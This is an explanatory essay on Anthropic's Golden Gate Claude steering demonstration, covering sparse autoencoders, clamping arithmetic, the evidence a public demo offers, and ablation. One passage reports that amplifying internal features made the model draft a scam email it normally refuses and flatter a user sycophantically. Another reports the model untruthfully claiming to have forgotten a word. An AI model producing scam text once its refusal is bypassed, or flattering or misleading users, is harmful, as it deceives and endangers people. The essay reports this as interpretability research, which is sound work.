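# Golden Gate Claude and other public steering demonstrations: evidence, communication, reputation and product test

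## What Golden Gate Claude was and how it was made

Golden Gate Claude was an altered version of Claude 3 Sonnet, a large language model made by Anthropic. Its answers tended to turn to the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, whatever the question. Anthropic opened it to the public on its chat website, claude.ai, in May 2024 and withdrew it after 24 hours. The company's researchers had found a pattern associated with the bridge in the numbers the model computes as it reads and writes, and they strengthened that pattern in every conversation. They did not instruct the model to talk about the bridge or retrain it on texts about it.

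The technique comes from interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside trained models. Interpretability results mostly reach the public as papers and diagrams, but people could talk to this one. Other companies, and later Anthropic, offered previews that let developers adjust such patterns themselves, and most of those previews have since closed. These demonstrations might count as scientific evidence, public explanation, a signal to recruits and customers, or a test of a possible product. Which description fits best depends a good deal on exactly what the researchers did to the model.

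### Twenty-four hours on claude.ai

On Tuesday 21 May 2024, before releasing Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). The paper reported that the team had extracted millions of interpretable patterns, called features, from Claude 3 Sonnet, the same model that Anthropic's customers were using at the time. The team had done this with a single-layer toy model eight months earlier, but nobody knew whether the method would work on a commercial one. The Golden Gate Bridge was among the first four features that the paper discusses, and the team had already tried amplifying it in the laboratory. According to Anthropic's plain-language summary of the paper, when asked about its physical form, the ordinary model answered that it had none because it was an AI, but with the bridge feature amplified it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge".

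Two days after publishing the paper, Anthropic put a model with the same alteration on claude.ai, where visitors could reach it by clicking a small bridge logo at the side of the page. Anthropic said in its announcement that the chatbot would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll if someone asked how to spend ten dollars. It would also respond to a request for a love story with one about a car that longs to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day.

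*Golden Gate Claude*, a blog post by the software developer Simon Willison (2024), gives a fuller record. Willison asked for names for a pet pelican, and the first suggestion was "Golden Gate", for the bird's striking orange colour and beautiful suspension cables. He also asked for a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels. The answer is laid out as a recipe, with ingredients, quantities and numbered steps, and much of it is sensible, including the flour, sugar and two kinds of chocolate chips. It also lists a box of bridge-baked bricks and a gallon of seawater, and includes an instruction to let the fog roll in. A notice on the screen warned users not to expect "reasonable" responses.

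Willison's entry, dated 24 May, ends with an update saying that the model seemed to have gone, about 24 hours after its release. Anthropic later added the same figure to its announcement. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, published in November 2024, Anthropic's chief executive remembered the demo as lasting "a couple days", but the two written records agree and one was written at the time.

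Anthropic said it released Golden Gate Claude to let people "see the impact our interpretability work can have". It said being able to find and alter features made it more confident that it was beginning to understand how large language models work. It also pointed to future uses in safety, since the same technique can raise or lower features connected with dangerous computer code, criminal activity or deception. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes the chatbot as a research demonstration but appears under the heading "Product" on the company's website.

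First-hand accounts from staff describe what the demo did but give little detail on how it came about. Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the researchers had found a direction in one of the network's layers and "just turned that way up". He called the release "kind of half a joke", though one that illustrated the method. Emmanuel Ameisen, a co-author of the paper, similarly said in *The Utility of Interpretability*, a June 2025 Latent Space podcast interview, that the team found the feature for the bridge and set it to be always on. Neither description covers who proposed a public version, who approved it, or how engineers put it into service.

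At the end of the paper, Templeton and colleagues credit Andy Jones with extending the software that records activations and injects altered ones into the model, Jack Lindsey with building an interface for steering, and Tom Conerly with making it faster. So the team had a working tool by the time it published. The chatbot came out two days after the paper, which suggests either that Anthropic prepared the two together or that the tool was easy to adapt. The published accounts leave both possibilities open.

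### Activations and features

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it passes a long list of numbers through a series of layers. The numbers that the model computes as it runs are its activations. Its weights are the numbers set during training, which stay the same from one conversation to the next. In a transformer, the type of network behind Claude and its competitors, each layer computes a result from the list and adds it to the list. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

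An observer can learn very little from reading the list directly because, as Anthropic explained in the summary, each concept is spread over many neurons (roughly, the individual numbers) and each neuron helps represent many concepts. The team's method for getting around this relies on two hypotheses about how networks store information. Both are easier to state geometrically, by treating a list of D numbers as an arrow in a space of D dimensions.

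According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in that space. The more strongly the concept is present, the longer the arrow's component in that direction. The superposition hypothesis adds that a network can store more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost, rather than exactly, perpendicular. Ameisen told Latent Space that a model with only two neurons, whose space is a flat plane, could still fit five concepts by arranging them like the spokes of a wheel. Neighbouring spokes would interfere with each other somewhat. A space with very many dimensions has room for a vast number of nearly perpendicular directions, so there is less interference per concept.

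A feature is a direction in the model's activations that tends to be active when a particular concept is present. Whether networks really work this way is not fully settled. Templeton and colleagues say they are fairly persuaded that features and superposition make a useful theory, but they acknowledge that researchers have not tested it much.

### The sparse autoencoder

Even if features exist, nobody knows their directions in advance. To find them, the team used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network trained to express the big model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

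It has two parts. The encoder takes an activation x and computes one number for each dictionary entry, expressing how active that feature is; where the result would be negative, it outputs zero. The decoder stores a direction for each entry. It multiplies every direction by its activity and adds the lot together, along with a constant b:

x̂ = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_F d_F

Here x̂ is the reconstruction of x, F is the size of the dictionary, each d is a direction of length one, and each a is the activity of the corresponding feature. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average, over a great many activations:

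‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + a_F)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises feature activity, so that the network learns to account for each activation with few features. The team set λ, which balances the two terms, to 5. Nobody gives the autoencoder a list of concepts. If one of its directions corresponds to a bridge, that is because the direction helped to compress the data.

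Templeton and colleagues applied this to the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Using the residual stream took less compute than the main alternative, and they expected the middle layer to hold more abstract concepts because it comes after the model has processed the raw wording and before it produces an output. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations.

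Of the 34 million features in the largest dictionary, about 65 per cent were dead, meaning that they never became active over a sample of ten million tokens. That leaves around 12 million in use, and these do not cover all the information in the model. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough on request, but the team found features for only about 60 per cent of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often it appeared in text. Common chemical elements almost always had one, while rare elements often did not. One would therefore expect a dictionary of this size to include a feature for a world-famous bridge.

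### How the bridge feature got its label

Training produces a numbered list of directions without names. The bridge feature is entry 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary. To learn what an entry stands for, researchers run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages on which the feature is most active. Doing this for millions of features takes considerable engineering. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes a dataset of 100 million tokens, which the team split among many machines. For each feature, the machines kept the tokens on which it was most active and a random sample of the other tokens on which it was active. A person or another language model then reads the passages and proposes a description.

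The passages that activate feature 31,164,353 most strongly are clearly about the Golden Gate Bridge. In one, a local describes the park next to it, in another a traveller hurries to see it before sunset, and a third mentions its distinctive colour. To check the label more formally, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, grade roughly a thousand passages on which the feature was active. The scale runs from 0, for a label irrelevant to the passage, to 3, for one that cleanly identifies the activating text. Passages with strong activity scored high, and essentially all of them refer to the bridge. Passages with weaker activity fit the label less well, and some are about other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions.

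The team also fed in the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, with any English in brackets removed. In every example they show, the bridge feature had the highest average activity of all the features in the dictionary. It also responded to a photograph of the bridge, even though the autoencoder had been trained only on activations from text. The autoencoder's training data also contained no conversations in the format Claude uses with its customers, which is where the public would encounter the feature.

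These checks mainly support the claim that when the feature is strongly active, the bridge is being discussed. It is harder to measure whether the feature becomes active whenever the bridge is discussed, and Templeton and colleagues report having more trouble with this. They also chose their four opening examples because they were easy to interpret, and warn against taking them as typical.

Even in this easy case, the label proved slightly inaccurate. Ameisen told Latent Space that the team later realised the feature "wasn't really like a Golden Gate Bridge feature" and had more to do with being in awe of the bridge's beauty. That would explain why the chatbot gushed about the bridge rather than just mentioning it. Researchers had named the feature after reading passages about the bridge. Many of these were presumably written by admirers, so it would have been hard to tell from them whether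 the feature represented the bridge or admiration for it.

### Clamping, step by step

Steering means changing a model's output by raising or lowering a feature while the model runs. Clamping is the form of steering that holds the feature at a fixed value whatever the input. Templeton and colleagues set out their procedure near the end of the paper, and it comes to four operations:

1. Run the model as usual up to the middle layer, and take the activation x for the token in hand.
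2. Pass x through the autoencoder to get the reconstruction x̂. Subtract this from x. What remains is the error, e = x − x̂, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to capture.
3. Replace the bridge feature's current activity a with a chosen value c, leave every other feature alone, and compute the reconstruction again.
4. Add the error e back in, and let the remaining layers carry on from the result, x′.

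The model does this for every token, in the user's question as well as in its own reply.

The team added the error term back because the reconstruction misses up to about a third of the variation in the activations. If it had passed only the reconstruction to the later layers, the model would have lost that portion on every token, and any odd behaviour might have come from that loss instead of the steering. With the error included, setting c equal to a returns the original activation exactly, so any difference in the output comes from changing the one feature.

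This also makes the algebra short. The old reconstruction contains the term a·d, where d is the bridge direction, and the new one contains c·d in its place. Everything else is the same before and after, so:

x′ = x + (c − a)d

Suppose that the bridge feature's highest activity in the training data was 5, and that the researchers clamp it at ten times that, so c = 50. A user asks about pretzels, and the feature's activity on the current token is a = 0.2. The model then adds 50 − 0.2 = 49.8 units of the bridge direction to the activation.

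Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, so that we can follow the whole procedure by hand. Let x be (2, −1) and let the bridge direction d be (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. Suppose the autoencoder reconstructs x as (1.8, −0.7), leaving an error of (0.2, −0.3). Removing 0.2 units of d and adding 50 changes the reconstruction to (31.68, 39.14). Adding the error back gives (31.88, 38.84), the same result as using the formula directly to calculate (2, −1) + 49.8 × (0.6, 0.8).

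The push swamps everything else in this example because the example has only two dimensions. The team scales activations so that their average squared length equals the number of dimensions. A stream with 4,096 dimensions (again an invented figure, since Anthropic has not published the real one) would have a typical length of about 64, compared with a push of 50. Some of the information about pretzels could survive that push, as the flour and chocolate chips did in Willison's recipe.

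The formula also shows that clamping, unlike adding a fixed amount of the bridge direction, adds an amount that depends on how active the feature already is. The model adds 50 units where the feature is inactive and 45 where it is already at its maximum of 5. The feature ends at the same value either way, so the later layers receive an equally strong bridge signal on the word "pretzel" and on the bridge's own name. Each new token also becomes part of the text that the model reads next, so every mention of the bridge makes further mentions more likely, even apart from the clamp.

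In their own experiment, Templeton and colleagues set the bridge feature to ten times its training maximum, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Setting a feature for transport infrastructure to five times its maximum was enough to make the model mention a bridge where it otherwise would not. Interesting results usually required values outside a feature's natural range. The researchers guess that this is because a real mention of the bridge activates several related features together, while the experiment raises only one. They typically tried values between −10 and 10 times the maximum. At around a hundred times, the model tends to produce nonsense.

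Neither the announcement nor the staff accounts include the steering strength Anthropic used for the public chatbot. Amodei said "way up" without giving a number, and Ameisen was explaining steering in general when he spoke of artificially setting a feature "to a hundred." The tenfold figure comes from the paper's experiment, and the public version may have used a different setting.

### How this differs from a prompt or from retraining

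Anthropic said in its announcement that it had not made Golden Gate Claude with a system prompt or fine-tuning, which would have been easier ways to make a chatbot obsessed with the bridge. A system prompt, the simplest method, is text that the operator places before every conversation and that the user normally does not see. It might tell the model to pretend to be the Golden Gate Bridge. The model responds to this instruction as it would to any other text, and its internal workings are not altered. In fine-tuning, engineers change the model's weights by training it further on new examples, in this case perhaps thousands of conversations about the bridge.

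Clamping changes the activations at one layer and leaves the text and the weights alone. Removing the clamp restores the original model. Anthropic called this "a precise, surgical change", which is a fair description of the intervention, since it alters only one term in a sum of millions. The effects can be broader, because all the later layers work from the altered activation.

Clamping also differs less from fine-tuning than it may seem to. On the many tokens where the bridge feature is inactive, clamping adds the same fixed vector every time, and an engineer could write that vector into the network's weights as a constant. The two methods differ in how people arrive at the change. Fine-tuning adjusts weights in whatever way improves the model's performance on the examples, and afterwards nobody can say what a given adjustment does. Anthropic calls the result "a new black box". With clamping,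 the researchers picked out one direction, named it based on what activates it, and then turned it up.

Other researchers had been steering smaller models for some time before 2024 by altering their activations, usually along a direction built for a chosen quality. To build one, they averaged the model's activations on passages that showed the quality, did the same for passages that lacked it, and subtracted one average from the other. Templeton and colleagues compared this method with their features in seven cases, building each direction from only a few examples. In two cases it steered the model about as well as the feature did, and in the other five only the feature worked. They call the comparison qualitative and note that the older method might match or beat theirs with more examples. The bridge was not among the seven cases, so the comparison doesn't show whether the older method would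 have produced much the same chatbot. They say the advantage of their dictionary of features is that it finds directions nobody had thought to look for.

Steering the model in some of those directions produced undesirable behavior. Claude 3 Sonnet normally refuses to write a scam email, but it drafted one when the team strongly activated a feature that responds to such emails. Another feature, for sycophantic praise, led the model to flatter a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses". Anthropic pointed out in its summary of the paper that customers cannot manipulate the model this way. Golden Gate Claude did not change that, because visitors could talk to the steered model but only Anthropic could choose the feature and the strength of the clamp.

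## What a public demonstration lets an outsider check

Only Anthropic controlled the clamp, so visitors to Golden Gate Claude had to judge it by the text it produced. *Public Experiments and Displays of Virtuosity*, a 1988 paper by the sociologist of science Harry Collins, discusses audiences in a similar position. Collins distinguishes experiments from public demonstrations. The people running an experiment don't know how it will turn out, and specialists may go on arguing about whether it worked and what it means. In a public demonstration, the demonstrators stage a result they already expect for an audience outside the laboratory, and their skill lies in preparing and rehearsing until the performance goes smoothly.

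The two can look identical to a spectator. Telling them apart means asking whether the outcome was in doubt, who set the conditions, and what a witness could properly infer. Collins examined these questions through two crashes staged in 1984.

### The train and the airliner

Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board moved spent nuclear fuel by rail in strong containers called flasks, which many people did not trust. On 17 July 1984, at Old Dalby in Leicestershire, the board drove an unmanned train into a flask at 100 miles an hour. The flask held, and of the 100 pounds per square inch to which engineers had pressurised it beforehand, it lost only 0.29 pounds per square inch, according to ANS's *A look back at 1984 U.K. spent fuel flask test* (2020). The board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, told the cameras that if this did not convince people, "they're not going to be convinced by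 anything". Millions of people watched the crash live or on the news, according to Collins and Pinch's *Crash!* (2002).

Before the train crash in July 1984, the board's engineers already had strong evidence that the flask would survive. *Smash Hit! Magnox Lesson for Today* (Tso, Vince and Young, 2007) describes a four-year programme, costing about £4 million, that included the crash. Engineers had dropped half-, quarter- and eighth-scale models from 9 and 18 metres. In March 1984 they dropped a full-sized production flask from 9 metres, and it behaved as they had predicted from the model tests. The crash still had some research value, since it let them compare the damage from the regulatory drop test with the damage from a severe accident.

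The board also chose the accident, with some care. Tso and colleagues report that a hazard study covered 1,535 kilometres of road and rail routes and counted 937 bridges that the flask traffic crossed. Other experts still objected to details that a television viewer would not have noticed, two of which Collins reported. There were no rails beyond the point of impact, where they might have pierced the flask, and the board had removed the wheels of the flask's wagon, which might have dug into the ground and made the blow worse. Engineers would have to judge whether either change mattered. A viewer could infer that this flask survived this collision. Marshall wanted viewers to conclude that the flasks were safe, which also depended on how well this collision represented the others that might happen.

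The second crash was on 1 December 1984 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) were testing a fuel additive meant to stop kerosene from forming a flammable mist when an aircraft's tanks burst. They filled an old Boeing 720 with 76,000 pounds of the treated fuel and flew it by remote control towards eight steel posts, which were supposed to slice open the wings while the fuselage slid through intact. NASA's *Controlled Impact Demonstration* (2009) describes more than four years of preparation and 14 preliminary flights. The left wing touched the ground first and the aircraft slewed round. One of the posts destroyed an engine on the right wing, and a fireball engulfed the fuselage. Crews needed more than an hour to put the fire out.

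Viewers could reasonably conclude that the additive had failed. NASA concluded much the same in its 2009 fact sheet, and the FAA gave up trying to make airlines use the fuel. However, Hayduk (1986), in *Full-Scale Transport Controlled Impact Demonstration*, described the crash as much more severe than planned and generally considered unrepresentative of the survivable accidents in which the additive was supposed to help. The film also didn't show that the crash had exposed a large quantity of degraded fuel. Jet engines could not burn the treated fuel directly, so a device on each engine first broke the additive down. Collins also noted that some passengers could have escaped, and that unburned fuel had helped to cool the flames at first.

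The airliner was called a demonstration and rehearsed like one, but it was closer to an experiment, because its outcome was in doubt and the organisers lost control of the conditions. The train was closer to a pure demonstration, though Marshall presented it to the public as a decisive test. Both spectacles were vivid, but drawing conclusions from them required facts that only specialists had.

### What visitors to claude.ai controlled

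Golden Gate Claude was closer to a demonstration than an experiment. Anthropic's researchers had already seen the model call itself the bridge when they amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature, so they knew roughly what would happen. They did not know how it would answer every question, and Anthropic warned that it might behave in "unexpected—even jarring" ways. But the announcement contains no request for visitors to report what they found, and no hypothesis that their conversations could have refuted.

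Visitors to claude.ai could ask for a recipe, a sonnet or a proof, then reword the request and try again. Viewers of the televised 1984 train crash could not ask the electricity board to repeat it with the flask on its side. The freedom to choose prompts matters because authors choose the transcripts that go into a paper. If the bridge had appeared only in answers to a few well-chosen prompts, visitors would soon have found out. A day of open access was therefore a fair test of one claim, that the effect was broad.

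Visitors could not lower the clamp to see whether mentions of the bridge declined gradually, or try a different feature for comparison. The chat page showed them only the text, and they had no access to the activations, the model's weights or the autoencoder.

### Could a hidden prompt have done it?

Anthropic could instead have placed an instruction before every conversation with the ordinary Claude 3 Sonnet, telling it to keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge, to say it was the bridge if anyone asked, and never to reveal the instruction. The company denied doing this, but visitors could not see whether there was such an instruction.

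An observation helps to decide between two explanations only if one of them makes it more likely than the other does. In symbols, for an observation O:

odds of steering after O = odds before O × P(O | steering) / P(O | hidden prompt)

Suppose 95 per cent of replies mention the bridge under steering, and 95 per cent do so under the prompt (these figures are invented). The ratio of the two rates is then 1, so even a thousand replies about the bridge don't change the odds that the model was steered rather than prompted. Most of the replies that made the chatbot famous have this problem, because a model that is good at role-play can also write about a car in love with a bridge or put seawater in a pretzel recipe.

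A visitor could also test for a hidden prompt by asking the chatbot to repeat its instructions. If it recited the prompt word for word, that would be strong evidence against steering, though a model can also invent instructions it never received. A failure to recite the prompt would prove little, because the prompt included an instruction not to reveal it.

A better way to tell a steered model from a prompted one is to ask it to stop mentioning the bridge. The clamp stays active while the model processes that request, so a steered model would probably keep mentioning the bridge even while trying to comply. A prompted model has two conflicting instructions and could follow the more recent one. Tasks unrelated to the bridge, such as long multiplication or writing a short computer program, might also distinguish the two. A large change to the activations in the middle of the network could cause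 errors in the steered model's working, whereas a model prompted to play a part can usually still do arithmetic.

Suppose a wrong answer to some multiplication is 60 per cent likely under steering and 20 per cent likely under the prompt. One error then multiplies the odds of steering by 3, and three independent errors multiply them by 27. Three errors would be strong evidence of steering, but only a visitor who knew both percentages could calculate this. A visitor could have estimated the percentage for the prompt by telling Claude 3 Sonnet, which was in ordinary use at the time, to act as the bridge, setting it the same multiplications and counting the errors. The visitor could not have estimated the percentage for steering, because it depends on a strength that Anthropic had not disclosed and on a model that nobody outside the company could steer.

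A patient visitor could have shown that the chatbot did not behave like Claude under any of some twenty prompts. Each failed imitation would have made the hidden-prompt theory less plausible, because a prompt that reproduced the behaviour would have to be strange and work across every topic visitors raised. But these failures could not rule the theory out, since someone could always propose another prompt, perhaps one that told the model to apologise for mentioning the bridge, mention it again and get its sums wrong.

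Even if an outsider could rule out a prompt as the cause of the chatbot's behavior, fine-tuning could still explain it. A model retrained on thousands of conversations about the bridge has no instruction to leak, and it might well keep mentioning the bridge after a user asks it to stop. The older averaging method of steering might also have produced a similar chatbot. Anthropic wanted the public to see the effect of its particular method, but no conversation could isolate that effect.

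| What Anthropic claimed | What a visitor could do about it |
|---|---|
| Most replies turn to the bridge | Check it directly, with any prompt |
| No system prompt is at work | Rule out particular prompts by comparison, but not all of them |
| Nobody fine-tuned the model | Nothing conclusive |
| The change acts on a feature that responds to mentions and pictures of the bridge | Nothing; the evidence is in the paper |
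| The same technique can alter safety-related features | Nothing; the evidence is in the paper |

It was still reasonable to believe Anthropic. Its researchers had described the procedure in a paper under their own names, and they already had a working steering tool, so faking the result would have saved little effort and risked considerable embarrassment. But these reasons for trusting Anthropic and its paper would have been just as good if the chatbot had never gone online.

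### Demonstrations that outsiders can repeat

Outsiders can check more when a developer publishes a model's weights and someone publishes an autoencoder trained on that model. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts features from many such models, lets visitors do much of what only Anthropic could do in May 2024.

Neuronpedia's largest model in late 2025 was Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which it paired with an autoencoder from the interpretability company Goodfire. Its newsletter *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* announced that users could look up features and run their own prompts to see which features became active. From 22 November, they could also steer the model. A batch request could carry up to four prompts of 256 tokens each. The developers joked that the release was just in time for researchers who had to answer reviewers at ICLR, a machine-learning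 conference. Those researchers are a much more specialised audience than the people who clicked on the bridge logo.

An outsider could try to repeat the Golden Gate demonstration on *llama3.3-70b-it · 50-resid-post-gf*, Neuronpedia's public page for this autoencoder, which reads the residual stream at layer 50. They could enter a passage about the bridge, see which features responded, and test the label of any that looked right. Ameisen said the feature in Claude responded to awe rather than to the bridge. To check whether the same was true of this one, the outsider could compare its activity on a dull maintenance report about the bridge and on a rapturous description of a cathedral. They could then ask the model the same question while raising the feature, lowering it, or steering an unrelated one.

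Labels need this kind of checking because language models write many of them. Neuronpedia replaced many of its labels for features in Google's Gemma 2 models after developing a new method of generating labels, even though the features themselves had not changed.

Outsiders can check the Neuronpedia demonstration without trusting the website, whose operators could add a hidden prompt as easily as Anthropic could. The Neuronpedia page gives the name of the autoencoder file, and anyone with that file and Llama's weights can run the whole procedure on a machine where no operator can add anything. The machine would have to be large, because 70 billion weights at two bytes each take up 140 gigabytes. By the same arithmetic, the weights of Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba that visitors to the site can also steer, take up only 8 gigabytes.

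Qwen3-4B is steered using an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influence one another and the next word on a single prompt. Circuit Tracer, the site's tool for making these graphs, lets visitors edit the prompt and generate a new graph to see which connections remain. For the small model Gemma 2 2B, visitors can also switch between two independently made sets of transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. If an explanation holds with only one set, it may reflect the transcoders more than the model.

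The graphs come with scores for how much of the model's computation they account for, where 1 means they leave nothing out. Giuseppe Birardi, whose work Neuronpedia cites, automatically simplified such graphs for questions about American state capitals and reported scores of about 0.54 and 0.83 on the site's two measures. Anthropic's chatbot came with no comparable figure, so visitors could not tell how much of its behaviour the bridge feature explained.

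By 2026 the site's menu also listed three newer tools, called Assistant Axis, Natural Language Autoencoders and Jacobian Lens. As with steering, outsiders can check the results more thoroughly if the model and the tool's own files are available to run elsewhere.

Repeating the bridge demonstration on Llama would show that clamping a feature can produce a chatbot like Golden Gate Claude. That would make Anthropic's account of its May 2024 demonstration more plausible, but it could not establish what was running on claude.ai at the time, because only Anthropic has those records.

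## What amplifying a feature proves about a model

Even if Anthropic's account of the clamp is fully accurate, the demonstration might reveal a lot or only a little about how Claude 3 Sonnet normally works. Anthropic said in its announcement that finding and altering features "makes us more confident" that researchers are beginning to understand language models. It had made a stronger claim two days earlier in its plain-language summary of the paper. There it argued that because changing a feature produces a matching change in behaviour, features "causally shape" what the model does and are "likely to be a faithful part" of how it represents the world.

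Anthropic did not set out its reasoning step by step, but it seems to go like this:

1. The feature is active when the text is about the Golden Gate Bridge.
2. Amplifying the feature makes the model write about the bridge.
3. So the feature represents the bridge, and the model uses it.
4. So researchers understand part of how the model works.

A model uses a feature, in this sense, if its later layers would compute something different without it on ordinary text.

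### Believing in what one can manipulate

Ian Hacking, a Canadian philosopher of science, defended this kind of inference in *Representing and Intervening* (1983). Philosophers had long argued over whether electrons exist or are a useful fiction for predicting measurements. Hacking described an experiment in which physicists measured the electric charge on a ball of niobium, hoping to find free quarks. To adjust the charge, they sprayed the ball with positrons or electrons. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real". He argued that physicists could revise most of their theory of the electron and still have good reason to believe that electrons exist, because they rely on them to do other work.

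Features could use a defence like this, since researchers infer them from statistics. Templeton and colleagues chose the label "Golden Gate Bridge" by reading passages where the feature was active. They then raised the feature on prompts where it was inactive, and the model talked about the bridge anyway. They point out that the label correctly predicted an effect in circumstances that had played no part in choosing it. That would be a remarkable coincidence if the label merely summed up some passages that an algorithm happened to group together.

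But Hacking asked for more than an effect. He thought scientists commit themselves to believing in something when they use it to investigate something else, not when they only experiment on it. The niobium experiment supported the reality of the electrons the physicists were using, not the quarks they were looking for. Golden Gate Claude mostly displayed the feature itself rather than using it to investigate something else.

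Another of the team's experiments comes closer to Hacking's standard. The researchers asked Claude to forget a word, which a transformer cannot do, and Claude replied that it had. A feature for internal conflict was active just before the reply. When the researchers clamped this feature to twice its maximum, Claude replied with the word and an explanation that it could not actually forget. They used the feature as a tool for studying an untruthful answer, though on only one prompt.

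The comparison with electrons also fails in one respect, because the open question is whether the model used the bridge direction before anyone amplified it, not whether the direction exists. Any list of numbers of the right length defines a direction, and a large enough push along almost any direction will change what the model writes.

### Text that activates the feature weakly

Templeton and colleagues use "specificity" to mean how reliably a concept is present when its feature is active. Their scores for the bridge feature, on a scale from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the passage) to 3, were consistently high only where the feature was strongly active. Weak activations appear to be so much more common than strong ones that the typical passage that activates the feature would score 0.

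The team offers several possible explanations for the low scores at weak activations. The strength of a feature may reflect the model's confidence that a concept is present. The feature may respond strongly to central examples and weakly to related ones, such as other San Francisco landmarks. The autoencoder may have separated the features imperfectly, directions that are not quite perpendicular may interfere with each other, or the label may be slightly wrong. The low scores don't trouble the researchers much, because the largest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour.

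How serious the problem looks depends on whether one counts tokens or adds up the feature's activity. For example, if the feature were active at 0.2 on 900 tokens unrelated to the bridge and at 4 on 100 tokens that mention it, the label would be wrong for 90 per cent of the tokens. But the unrelated tokens would contribute only 900 × 0.2 = 180 units of activity, against 100 × 4 = 400 from the bridge tokens, so the label would cover 69 per cent of the total activity.

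The other 31 per cent would still matter if later layers used it. A weak bridge signal might combine with other features to represent a different landmark, or a colour. Clamping the feature at ten times its maximum cannot reveal such a use, because it tests only high activations, where the label fits best. Weak activations, unlike strong ones, provide very little evidence that the text is about the bridge.

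### Pushing the model beyond its normal range

The public chatbot mainly supported one of the four steps, the claim that amplifying the feature makes the model write about the bridge. The paper illustrates this with one short exchange, whereas visitors to claude.ai could see how broad the effect was. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* fairly summarises the result, saying the chatbot showed that changes to very specific features could have a big impact on a model's behaviour. Only the paper supports the other three steps.

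It is harder to infer from the chatbot's behaviour that the model normally uses the feature. Setting the feature to ten times its training maximum puts the model in a state that ordinary text does not produce, and its behaviour in that state may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

The bridge direction might, for example, simply promote certain words. The model scores each possible next token by comparing the final residual stream with that token's output direction. Because the stream is a running total, a vector added at the middle layer carries through to the end unless later layers cancel it. If the bridge direction d overlaps slightly with the output direction u for the word "bridge", so that d · u = 0.1, and later layers don't change the effect, the push of 49.8 units in the earlier example raises the score of "bridge" by 4.98. Scores are logarithmic, so this multiplies the odds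 of "bridge" against an unaffected word by e^4.98, or about 145. A natural activation of 5 would multiply them by only about 1.6. A model with this clamp would mention bridges constantly, even if the direction had never helped it to understand anything.

Templeton and colleagues have better evidence against this explanation from other features than from the bridge. One of these features is active on the names of functions that add numbers in computer code. The team showed the model a function that multiplies 1 by 2 and asked for the output. With the addition feature clamped to five times its maximum, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs. The answer depends on the two numbers in the prompt, which suggests that the later layers carried out an addition, although a direction that promoted words about adding might have produced the model's explanation.

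Another feature activates on many kinds of coding mistake, including division by zero and a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. When the team clamped it to three times its maximum on correct code, the model invented an error message. When they clamped it to minus five times its maximum on code with a mistake, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the mistake.

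These results make it more plausible that the bridge feature does more than promote words, but the team reports no comparable test of that feature. One such test could be to ask the clamped model which ocean a fictional lighthouse overlooks and check whether the answer changes to the Pacific.

### Taking a feature away

Removing a feature, or ablation, is a more direct test of whether the model uses it. Ablation sets the feature's activity to zero and leaves everything else alone. In the clamping formula, c becomes 0, so x′ = x − ad. The change is never larger than the feature's natural activity, and zero is a normal value for a feature that is inactive most of the time.

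Templeton and colleagues tested Claude 3 Sonnet on a few incomplete sentences, including "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". The model correctly answers Sacramento, and its next most likely capital is Albany. The team ablated, or removed, each active feature in turn and measured how much the gap between the two cities' scores changed. The five features with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team. The sentence does not mention California, Los Angeles or the Lakers, so these features look like intermediate steps in working out the answer.

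The researchers then asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The features for Bryant and the Lakers again had the largest effects on the answer, Boston, but the features for California and Los Angeles now had little effect. This is a useful control, because features that simply accompanied any mention of Bryant should have had about the same effect in both cases. In another sentence, John says he wants to be alone, and the model has to say how he feels. The two features that most favoured "sad" over "happy" were for wanting to be alone and for sadness.

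Ablation requires a separate run of the model for every active feature at every token. A sentence of 12 tokens with 250 active features each would need 3,000 runs. The team therefore also used a quick estimate called attribution. Let g be the gradient of the gap between the two scores, a list of numbers that records how fast the gap changes as the activation moves in each dimension. Then, for a feature with activity a and direction d:

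attribution = a(g · d)

If a is 4 and g · d is 0.3, the attribution is 1.2, so removing the feature should narrow the gap by about 1.2. This estimate wrongly assumes that the rest of the network responds linearly. Even so, Templeton and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.81 between attribution and the measured effect of removing a feature across the Bryant and John sentences.

The correlation between how active a feature was and how much its removal mattered was only 0.12. In the Bryant sentence, the Lakers feature ranked 70th by activity, California 97th and Los Angeles 162nd. A high ranking by activity is therefore poor evidence that the model relies on a feature. This weakens part of the case for the bridge feature, which was the most active feature on Wikipedia's opening sentence about the bridge in several languages. The paper's ablation results do not include the bridge. Anthropic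 could have removed the feature while the model answered which strait the bridge crosses, to see whether the answer got worse.

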